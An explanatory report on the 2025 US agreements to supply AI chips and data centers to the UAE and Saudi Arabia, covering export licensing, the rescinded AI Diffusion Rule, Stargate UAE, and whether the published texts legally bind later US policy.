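# US agreements to supply AI chips and data centers to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and whether they bind later US policy

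## What did the United States agree with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2025?

In 2025 the United States agreed to help the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia obtain AI chips and build very large data centers. Both countries pledged large investments in the United States and accepted in general terms that American technology must not reach US rivals. The two main government documents are the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, announced in May 2025, and the US-Saudi Strategic AI Partnership, announced that November. Companies also signed related contracts, the best known of which is for Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi for the American company OpenAI.

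The governments and the companies promised different things, though news coverage tends to treat their promises as a single Gulf chip deal. The most frequently quoted figure, 500,000 chips a year, does not appear in any of the official statements that announced the agreements.

### Chips, gigawatts and permission to export

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. For the leading models at the start of 2025, The Diplomat (2025) put the total at up to 10^26 operations, or 100 trillion times a trillion. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images, make this practical because they do thousands of calculations at once, while conventional processors do only a few. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the GPU market, followed its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 chip usually used for comparisons, with the more powerful Blackwell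 generation. Blackwell GB300 systems feature in several of the Gulf contracts. Here, "advanced AI chips" means processors of this class, powerful enough for US export rules to restrict them, and "compute" means their combined computing power.

Builders state the size of an AI data center in watts because electricity limits it. Owners can replace the chips every few years, but the power plants, grid connections and cooling equipment stay, and they limit how many chips of any generation the site can run. One gigawatt (GW), or a thousand megawatts (MW), would power a million homes, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*. A GB300 chip draws around two kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so a gigawatt can power very roughly half a million of them.

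In 2025, an exporter needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and applies American export controls. An export licence allows a given exporter to send controlled goods to a given recipient, usually with conditions. Even with a signed purchase contract, Nvidia could not ship these chips to a Saudi buyer without a licence.

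### The worry about China and the AI Diffusion Rule

The UAE is a longtime US ally, and its largest trading partner is China. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL, describes the difficulty this caused. The Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba Cloud operate in the UAE, and in February 2025 a source told Reuters that organized smugglers had been moving AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. Passing controlled chips, or remote use of them, to a party the export rules exclude is called diversion.

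Much of the American suspicion fell on G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that became the main Emirati party to the 2025 projects. Its shareholders include the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the UAE's ruling family and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 had used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies. It gave up both under US pressure, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in it.

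*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes the safeguards attached to Microsoft's investment in G42. The "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" is a contract between the two companies rather than the governments, though both governments helped negotiate it. It provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. In September 2024, the US government approved the export of advanced chips to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft operates. That same month, Sheikh Tahnoon and his American counterpart, Jake Sullivan, announced a "shared commitment to develop" a memorandum on AI between the two governments (White House, *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The idea of a US-UAE agreement on AI therefore predates the second Trump administration.

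In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide rules for who could buy AI chips, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS reasoned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance, but could bring large benefits if run by operators it had vetted. It therefore extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country and then relaxed it by country group, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). Eighteen close allies would have had nearly free access, adversaries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would have had none, and all other countries would have had limited access. Bean,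 in *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, lists both the UAE and Saudi Arabia in this middle tier, along with Israel, India, Switzerland and Poland.

Under a national cap, each middle-tier country could import chips with up to 790 million units of "total processing performance" between 2025 and 2027. BIS calculates this measure by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) converts the cap to about 50,000 H100 chips. In May 2025, Just Security put Colossus, Elon Musk's cluster in Tennessee and then the largest in the world, at 200,000 high-end chips, four times a country's three-year cap. Operators that BIS had approved in advance could use a separate route with demanding security conditions.

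Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule burdened American companies and insulted "dozens of countries" by demoting them to the second tier. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in Riyadh the same day that export controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners", KSL reported.

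The formal repeal has taken much longer. BIS promised a regulation to confirm the rescission and a replacement rule to follow. It did not send a final rule to the White House's regulatory office for review until 26 February 2026, and it withdrew the rule about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 still described parts of the Diffusion Rule as provisions that BIS does not enforce, and confirmed that an older licence requirement for certain groups of countries remains. The Gulf states therefore gained relief from the cap in May 2025, but their suppliers still needed licences.

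### Saudi Arabia, May 2025: company deals and a new company

Trump was in Riyadh on the day of the rescission, at the start of a Gulf tour. Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia announce tech investments in new partnership* (2025) reported that he and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's de facto ruler, signed a strategic economic partnership covering many industries. AI was a small part of the announcements, and nearly all of that part concerned companies.

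The White House published the official list of commitments in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). According to this document, the Saudi data-center firm DataVolt "is moving forward with plans" to spend $20 billion on AI data centers and energy infrastructure in the United States. Google, Oracle, Salesforce, Uber, the chipmaker AMD and DataVolt "are committing to invest $80 billion" in technology in both countries. The document contains no US government commitment on AI chips. However, a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail included deals to buy large quantities of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm among the week's Saudi commitments.

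Most of the chip deals ran through Humain, a company the White House list does not mention. The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, founded Humain that month, and the crown prince chairs it. Fortune (2025) saw a plain American interest in helping it along: US companies wanted Saudi capital, and the US government wanted the kingdom to depend on American technology and not on Chinese. Humain announced these contracts within days of its founding:

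- Nvidia would deliver 18,000 GB300 chips as the first phase of a planned 500 MW cluster, with a stated aim of several hundred thousand chips over five years.
- AMD would join a $10 billion project to develop another 500 MW, according to Bisnow's *Saudi Firms Pledge More Than $20B In Data Center Projects Across U.S*.
- Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, would invest more than $5 billion jointly with Humain in an "AI Zone" that Amazon would operate.

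Google Cloud also said that it would work with Humain on a $10 billion investment. Chavez reports that Humain wants to process 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030, with 6.6 GW of capacity. At two kilowatts each, the 18,000 chips in the first order would draw about 36 MW, or about 0.5 percent of that capacity. When Chavez wrote, five months after the announcement, nobody had disclosed an export licence for those chips.

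### The UAE, May 2025: the AI Acceleration Partnership

Two days after the Riyadh announcements, Trump was in Abu Dhabi, where the US government made an undertaking of its own. The US Department of Commerce and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs each published the same four-sentence text, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). Two longer announcements accompanied it. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) concerns the data-center site, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) covers the whole visit. Together, these documents contain the following undertakings.

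| Who | Undertaking, with the original verb | Where |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "will facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a 1 GW AI data center within a planned 5 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi | Framework text, US Department of Commerce |
| Both | "will work together to make more efficient" the process by which UAE funds invest in the United States | Framework text |
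| Both | "will establish a working group" within 30 days to implement the framework and assess progress | Framework text |
| UAE | "committing to invest in, build, or finance" US data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE | Visit fact sheet, White House |
| UAE | commitments to "further align their national security regulations" with those of the United States | Visit fact sheet |
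| UAE | "is committed to safeguarding advanced AI technologies" with measures against diversion | Campus announcement, US Department of Commerce |
| Both | "will work together to enhance Know-Your-Customer protocols", meaning checks on who uses the compute | Campus announcement |

The United States acts alone in only one row of the table, where the verb is "facilitate". The framework text does not mention chips, give dates for the campus, or provide a remedy if either side falls short. The Emirati undertakings are more specific, since an outsider could in principle check a commitment to match data centers in size and power.

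It is unclear exactly what the two countries signed. The White House announced that they "signed an AI agreement" that day, but none of the three documents names a signatory. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) referred to a framework "signed in May 2025" and to a commitment within it "to make matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The four published sentences contain no such commitment, so the signed document is probably longer than the published one. If it is, outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished part also contains an American promise about supply, and any argument about what Washington promised has to allow for that possibility.

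The UAE-US AI campus is to cover 10 square miles and draw on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 will build it, and American companies will run much of it. The Commerce Department described the compute there as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, that operate cloud data centers on the largest scale. From Abu Dhabi, they could serve customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area that holds nearly half of the world's population. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said American companies would "offer American-managed cloud services throughout the region". On this description, much of what the United States agreed to allow is the export of chips to American companies operating in the UAE.

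### Where the 500,000 chips come from

On 15 May, Reuters reported that the United States and the UAE had a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. The report, carried in Malay Mail, cites two anonymous sources, who said the arrangement would last at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. They said a fifth of the chips, 100,000 a year, would go to G42, and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country, such as Microsoft and Oracle. Reuters calculated that G42's share alone would give the UAE three to four times the computing power available to it under the Biden rules.

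The same sources described a draft that the governments were still negotiating and could change. One of them said that opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day, and that a working group would later decide what counted as an advanced chip and what security requirements would apply. When the official statements came out, neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned greater access to chips, according to a Reuters report published by KSL.

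The figure of 500,000 chips a year can be taken seriously as a planning figure. Reuters' sources also said that G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE, and the White House confirmed a version of that within the day. The figure also fits the size of the 5 GW campus, since 500,000 chips at two kilowatts each need about a gigawatt, and five years of imports at that rate would fill it. But even in the draft, Washington seems to have offered permission to import up to that many chips, not a promise that they would arrive, and Just Security accordingly called the figure an "export cap". Writing five months later, Chavez still described the total as uncertain and qualified it with "reportedly", a caution missing from much other writing on the subject.

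### Stargate UAE

A week later, on 22 May, six companies announced the campus's first tenant, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. Stargate is OpenAI's program of giant data centers, which began in the United States in January 2025, and this was its first project abroad. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) on mohamedbinzayed.ae, the UAE president's website, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, and Cisco provides network equipment and security. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and a partner in the American Stargate, takes part without a stated role. The companies expected the first 200 MW to start work in 2026.

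No government is a party to the Stargate UAE agreement. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that it had developed the agreement "in close coordination with the U.S. government", and thanked Trump for his support. It described the project and Emirati funding for Stargate sites in America as "dual investments". The companies' commitment was also looser than the launch ceremony suggested. They signed a memorandum of understanding, according to a Cisco announcement quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, and at that point had settled only the first 200 MW. Chavez expected the 1 GW phase to hold around 100,000 GB300 chips. At two kilowatts each, those chips would use 200 MW, so his figure more likely describes the opening stage, and a full gigawatt would power several times as many.

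The UAE government treats Stargate UAE as part of its understanding with Washington. Its ambassador called the project the "first mover" under the partnership in Al Otaiba (2025), *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. He also promised a "Regulated Technology Environment", in which Emirati organizations that acquire American chips would accept regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. But in October, Chavez found that Stargate UAE had no formal assurance agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42, and that the detailed security conditions were still unresolved. The private contract therefore depended on an export permission, which depended on security terms the governments had not yet agreed on.

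### November 2025: the Saudi partnership

Saudi Arabia had left the May meetings with contracts but with no government document on AI like the Emirati one. It got one when the crown prince visited Washington in November. (The UAE added a smaller paper of its own that month: on 2 November the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, and the Emirati industry minister, Sultan Al Jaber, signed a preliminary agreement on energy and AI, which The National (2025) reported.)

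On 18 November, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding on AI with Saudi Arabia that "gives the Kingdom access to world-leading American systems" and is also meant to protect US technology from outside powers. "Gives" is a stronger verb than any in the Emirati text. It is hard to know what the memorandum covers, because the White House told the reporter Kelley that no further details were available.

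In a second announcement, on 19 November, the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, issued a joint statement on their signing of the Strategic AI Partnership; a full copy is in ozardiplo's *Joint Statement* (2025). The two governments wrote that the partnership "encompasses the supply of advanced semiconductors", along with AI applications, infrastructure, the building of national capabilities and investment. Unlike the UAE framework, this is a published government text that mentions chips. It is vaguer in other respects, with no quantity or timetable and no indication of who is to supply what to whom. The Saudi contribution is the kingdom's land, energy and location, on which the partnership "capitalizes", and the American contribution is a "technology ecosystem". The Saudi money appears in the White House fact sheet instead, where the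 crown prince raises his investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

It is unclear whether the memorandum and the partnership are two documents or one. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) treats them as steps taken on successive days. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US say Strategic AI Partnership includes advanced semiconductor supply* (2025) dates the foreign ministers' signing to Tuesday the 18th, the day of the White House announcement, while Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) dates it to Wednesday.

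### The question these agreements raise

The United States has promised little in its published undertakings, but both Gulf governments have committed land, power supply and capital on the expectation that chips will keep coming. Washington has encouraged this expectation by granting the first large export permissions in November 2025 and allowing licence-free supply to selected recipients in the UAE in July 2026. After a meeting of the US-UAE partnership in spring 2026, The National (2026) reported that the agreements on chips remained "ironclad". "We are not hedging," Ambassador Al Otaiba says of his country's reliance on American technology, in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

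A later US government might want to slow AI down by capping the training of the most powerful models, holding back one kind of system, or restricting the supply of advanced chips everywhere. Some of these measures would leave data centers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh without the chips their owners expected. The Gulf governments might then say that the United States had broken its word. They might believe this even if they were legally wrong, and they could retaliate either way. An American official who foresaw this might decide against the slowdown before anyone complained, so promises of supply could become a reason not to slow AI down.

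## Are the agreements binding in law?

On the published evidence, neither agreement binds the United States under international law. Each looks like a nonbinding instrument, meaning a written understanding between governments that creates political expectations but no legal duties. This is provisional because the governments have probably not published everything they signed. Even a binding agreement would be hard for the Gulf states to enforce, since no court or tribunal clearly has the power to hear their complaint.

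### The forms an American commitment can take

The Constitution describes one way for the United States to bind itself to another country, a treaty that the president negotiates and then ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present consent. Presidents have also long made executive agreements, which skip the Senate vote but are equally binding under international law. Under American law, the president needs another source of authority to make one. The State Department recognizes three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026): an earlier treaty, a statute, or the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. An agreement that rests on a statute is a congressional-executive agreement, and one that rests on Article II alone is a sole executive agreement.

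| Form | What it requires | How the United States can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | Consent of two-thirds of the senators present, then ratification | Under its exit clause or general treaty law. Presidents have withdrawn without a Senate vote, and the Supreme Court declined to decide a challenge to this in 1979 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A statute that authorizes it in advance or approves it afterwards | On the same international grounds. Lawyers dispute whether a president can leave without Congress |
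| Sole executive agreement | The president's authority alone, within limits that courts have never drawn precisely | By presidential decision, on the same international grounds |
| Nonbinding instrument | Approval by the officials concerned | At any time, with no legal ground or notice |

The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements that settled financial claims against foreign governments, but has written little about other uses. The State Department has nonetheless relied on Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and a US-Ukraine investment fund. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) also discusses agreements that presidents justify as consistent with existing domestic law. That justification would suit chip exports fairly well, since BIS already has the power to license them. The Trump administration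 could therefore plausibly have offered either Gulf state a binding agreement on chip exports without any action by Congress, but there is no public sign that it did.

A nonbinding form would not be unusual. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) argues that nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow treaties and executive agreements, and that they include many of the most consequential recent US agreements. The memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad in June 2026 is a more recent example. Nonbinding agreements are also quicker to conclude. A federal agency must consult the State Department before signing a binding agreement but not before signing a nonbinding one, according to *International Commitments* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

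Negotiators who accept a nonbinding agreement give up some advantages of a binding one. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists several, including access to domestic courts and a way to signal commitment. It also notes that breaching a binding agreement may damage a state's reputation and bring reciprocal penalties, even where no court is likely to enforce the agreement.

### How to tell a binding text from a nonbinding one

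The State Department's tests for a binding agreement are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). The most important test is whether both governments intend to create legal duties, and not only political or moral ones. The regulation gives the Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War declaration on security in Europe, as an example of a political text. The terms must also be specific, because governments usually keep promises vague when they don't want to be legally bound. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" would be too vague, although some equally broad duties in the United Nations Charter are binding because the parties intended them to be. The lack of signatures, final clauses or an entry-into-force date is weaker evidence that an agreement isn't binding. A "memorandum of understanding" can be binding,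 because the title doesn't affect an agreement's legal status.

Drafters show whether they intend an agreement to be binding largely through their choice of verbs. "Shall" and "undertake" suggest a legal duty, while "intends to" suggests a political one. "Will" is ambiguous, since British officials use it in texts they regard as nonbinding and American practice is less settled. A clause that sends disputes to a court or arbitrators is strong evidence that the parties meant to be legally bound.

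An AI deal with definite enough commitments could bind the United States under international law even if the State Department had classified it as political rather than legal. In 1994 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that minutes signed four years earlier by the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement because they listed commitments the governments had accepted. It did so even though Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude one.

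### The UAE text

In the first of the four sentences that the US Department of Commerce published, the two governments "have agreed to establish" the partnership on the basis of "a set of joint commitments". These are the most legal-sounding words in the text, but the partnership they describe is a framework for cooperation, and the text does not list the commitments.

The second sentence, in which the United States "will facilitate" cooperation and the launch of the 1 GW data center, comes closest to an American promise. But "facilitate" does not specify how much the United States must do, so an American lawyer could argue that the government had done its part once it granted the first licenses. The cooperation must also meet "robust US security standards", which the US government writes. A lawyer for the UAE could point to the stated size of the data center, but to little else.

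Under the third sentence, the governments "will work together" to ease Emirati investment, which either could claim to have done by holding meetings. The fourth sentence is the only one with a deadline, which is 30 days to set up a working group. An outsider could check whether that was done, but it is a procedural step, and the group now exists. The text has no provisions on disputes, entry into force or withdrawal. As published, it fails the specificity test and contains little evidence that the governments intended to create legal duties.

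After the working group met on 26 March 2026, the State Department made a statement that is harder to dismiss. It reaffirmed the department's commitment to the agreement, including "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The published text does not mention chips, so either the signed agreement covers them or officials now interpret it as covering them.

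A government can bind itself by a public promise, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 about French statements on nuclear testing, but only if the promise is clear and the government intends to be legally bound. An emailed statement that gives no quantity or duration is unlikely to meet that test. If it did bind the United States, its condition on security compliance would not obviously excuse a cutoff made for another reason, such as a general slowdown of AI.

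### The Saudi text

The Saudi partnership looks more like a binding agreement in form but less like one in content. Both countries' foreign ministers signed it, and a foreign minister can bind a state without special authorization. The Saudi newspaper Okaz describes the signed text as a "strategic partnership document", separate from the joint statement announcing it, and only the statement appears to be public.

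That statement describes the partnership as reflecting the "firm commitment of both sides to advance innovation and technological progress", according to Argaam's *Saudi Arabia, US sign strategic AI partnership* (2025). This describes an attitude and commits neither side to an act. The clause on semiconductors only lists their supply as a subject of the partnership, and the other clauses that Arab News reported, such as one on closer ties between companies, are no firmer. None of this wording specifies an act that a court could order either government to perform. The White House used a stronger verb, "gives", but in its own summary, not in wording that Saudi Arabia is known to have signed.

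In the same period, the United States seems to have bound itself to Saudi Arabia on vehicle safety standards but not on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) mentions a recently signed agreement under which Saudi Arabia accepts vehicles and parts that meet American safety standards. The Congressional Research Service lists an agreement with Saudi Arabia on vehicle safety standards as binding and backed by statutory authority. For nuclear power, the House Republican Policy Committee expected a "123 agreement", a legally binding framework that the United States must have in place before it can license major exports of reactors and fuel. American law requires nothing similar for chip exports.

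### Did the State Department report either text to Congress?

A disclosure law ought to reduce some of the uncertainty. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive branch to send Congress its binding agreements other than treaties, and since September 2023 an amendment has extended it to "qualifying non-binding instruments". A nonbinding text qualifies if officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either congressional foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. The State Department must report each text to Congress by the end of the month after it is concluded, and must generally publish it within 120 days after it takes effect. The law exempts nonbinding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and classified texts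 are not published.

Both AI partnerships seem important enough to qualify. Relevant factors include public interest and whether a text addresses a significant new policy in relations with another country. Under the regulation, however, the State Department usually does not have to submit texts that record the general outcomes of senior officials' meetings if they become public within 30 days. The four UAE sentences could fit this exception, but unpublished parts of the UAE agreement would not. Neither would the Saudi document if the governments published only a statement about it.

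Neither partnership is among the twelve instruments in the State Department's *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026), its report to Congress of 30 January 2026. The list includes a joint fact sheet from a meeting with Australian ministers, so the department does not always use the exception for published outcomes. But most of the entries date from December 2025, while the UAE text was due to be reported by the end of June 2025 and the Saudi text by the end of December. It is unclear whether the department reported either in another month.

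Missing entries would prove little in any case. GAO found that the State Department had reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. Each month the department asks agencies to respond only if they have a nonbinding instrument to report, and GAO concluded that the department has no reasonable assurance of finding them all. A binding arrangement between the American and Emirati nuclear regulators took effect in September 2025 and appears in an April 2026 list from the State Department (2026).

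Two House Democrats, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks (2026), requested any agreement or memorandum with the UAE on export controls or diversion, and set a 2 September deadline for a reply. Meeks is the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which receives the State Department's reports, so his request suggests that he had not seen such a text.

His position also lets him bring a nonbinding text under the Act by writing to the secretary of state. But this letter went to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used the provision to request the texts of US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining deportees, and the State Department submitted them the following month. Unless an exemption applies, a similar letter about the UAE could lead to the disclosure of more than either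 government has published.

### If one of the texts were binding

If the signed UAE text is binding, a court would interpret it under the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has not ratified but largely accepts as customary law. The court would begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It could also consider how the two governments had applied the agreement, and the licences already granted and the March 2026 statement would help the UAE's case. Even if the text obliges Washington to license 500,000 chips a year, it would only have to permit the exports, so the United States would not be in breach if Nvidia had sold its chips elsewhere.

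The United States' best defence would be an essential-security exception, if the agreement contained one. Such clauses, common in trade and investment treaties, let a government take measures it considers necessary for its security. Without one, the United States would have to plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril that it could not avert any other way.

The United States, the UAE and Saudi Arabia all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose binding rules restrict export bans regardless of what the AI partnerships contain. Those rules include a security exception. The United States maintains that it alone decides when the exception covers its actions, but WTO panels have disagreed since 2019. A Gulf government that won a case against a US export ban could at most gain permission to retaliate in trade, not damages for past losses. It might not get even that permission,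 because the losing side can stall a ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped functioning in 2019.

A US government that had come to see advanced AI as far more dangerous might also plead a fundamental change of circumstances. This doctrine releases a state if conditions essential to its consent have changed in a way the parties did not foresee, and the change has radically transformed the duties it still has to perform. The plea would probably fail. In 1997 Hungary cited new environmental knowledge, among other changes, to justify leaving a treaty on Danube dams, and the ICJ rejected the plea because such developments had not been completely unforeseen. BIS cited AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks as grounds for export controls in January 2025, four months before the UAE framework, so the United States could hardly argue later that the danger was unforeseen.

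Withdrawal might be easier if the text allowed it. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state can generally withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and it must give 12 months' notice. Congress could still limit chip exports, because in American courts a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. The law would take effect domestically even if it put the United States in breach of the treaty.

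### Who could claim damages?

A state that breaks a binding agreement owes reparation, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia would struggle to find anywhere to claim it. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. The published AI texts contain no clause for settling disputes. The two governments could suspend their own commitments in response, but they could also do that if the agreements were purely political.

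Investment treaties often let foreign companies bring claims against a government before arbitrators. The United States does not appear to have such a treaty in force with either country. The White House's fact sheet refers to a Trade and Investment Framework Agreement with Saudi Arabia, and the UAE has one as well, but these agreements provide for regular talks and give investors no right to sue. A full investment treaty might not help much either, because it would protect Emirati investments in the United States but not a half-empty data center in Abu Dhabi.

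The US government is not known to be a party to any of the commercial contracts. G42 or Humain could in principle sue a supplier that failed to deliver, but sellers of controlled goods normally make delivery conditional on an export licence. American commercial law also generally excuses a seller when complying with a government order makes delivery impracticable. The buyers might recover deposits. Compensation for lost business looks unlikely, though nobody outside the companies can rule it out without seeing the contracts.

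### What the unpublished parts could change

American references to matching investments and chip access suggest that the signed UAE agreement is longer than the four sentences. If it is, the public does not know whether it contains a number of chips, a duration or a dispute clause. The same is true of the Saudi document. Either text might also include a sentence, common in American drafting, stating that it creates no legal obligations, which would leave little doubt that it is not binding.

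A chip quota would make a broken promise easier to identify, but it would not by itself make either text binding, because governments can make precise promises that are only political. If the text also used "shall" and provided for arbitration, the United States would face a real international claim for breaking its promise. The State Department would also have had to report the text to Congress as a binding agreement, although under the department's own regulations, failing to do so would not invalidate the agreement. Even then, the United States could stop the exports first and argue about compensation later, because the chips are exported under permissions it can withdraw.

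## How are the chips licensed, and how can permission be withdrawn?

Suppliers need an export licence from BIS to send advanced AI chips to Saudi buyers and most Emirati ones. Since July 2026, they have not needed a licence for a short list of recipients in the UAE, including G42 and eight American companies. BIS can withdraw either kind of permission quickly, with little risk that a court would stop it. G42's permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. Withdrawal stops further shipments but does not bring back chips that have already arrived.

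### From application to delivery

BIS has required licences to export advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia since late 2023, when it extended the controls it had first written for China to the Gulf and other regions. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance. The main threshold for the strictest category is 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800, and a GB300 more than double that. BIS later used the same measure to set the national caps in the AI Diffusion Rule.

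The exporter, not the buyer, applies for the licence. The exporter may be a company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, a cloud company equipping its own data center abroad, or Nvidia itself. The application describes the goods, states their value, and names everyone involved, including the end users and the "ultimate consignee", who receives the goods at the end of the journey. BIS then consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case goes up through committees of increasingly senior officials and can reach the president. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days for the whole process, but licensing chip exports to the Gulf has taken longer. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) blames "opaque deals and bureaucratic infighting" for repeated delays.

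BIS can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions. The conditions can limit where the chips go and who may use them, and can require regular reports. After delivery, BIS is supposed to check that the recipient complies. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE for this kind of work, but the agency's own chief calls enforcement understaffed, according to a headline in The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

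### The licences of 2025

American companies were licensed first. Microsoft already had older Nvidia chips in the UAE, and in September 2025 the Trump administration cleared it to send more, equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. The A100 dates from 2020, and the new shipments were to include GB300s, which do roughly eight times as much arithmetic per second at the same precision. The number of physical chips was therefore much smaller, about 7,500 if all the new chips were GB300s. They were for Microsoft's own data centers. The company described the safeguards as "stringent", the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

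G42 still had no licence of its own. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reports that a Microsoft executive called Microsoft's licence a "first step" towards licences for other American firms and possibly for G42.

That permission came nine days later, on 19 November, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, nearly five times Microsoft's allowance on the rough conversion above. Both companies had wanted far more. Just Security reports that G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. The authorization set an upper limit but did not require anyone to deliver chips.

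Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so the details were probably not final when it made the announcement. The department has not published them.

G42 and its supporters have publicly described some of its safeguards. G42 keeps the chips inside its Regulated Technology Environment, the compliance system that Ambassador Al Otaiba had promised in May 2025. Inc. Arabia's *The UAE’s G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports* reports that G42 built the system and had it approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing that G42 had also agreed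 to a "common operating picture", which would let American officials see whether anyone was misusing its clusters. The UAE Embassy describes this as a pilot that cryptographically tracks every workload down to the token, the small unit of text that a model processes.

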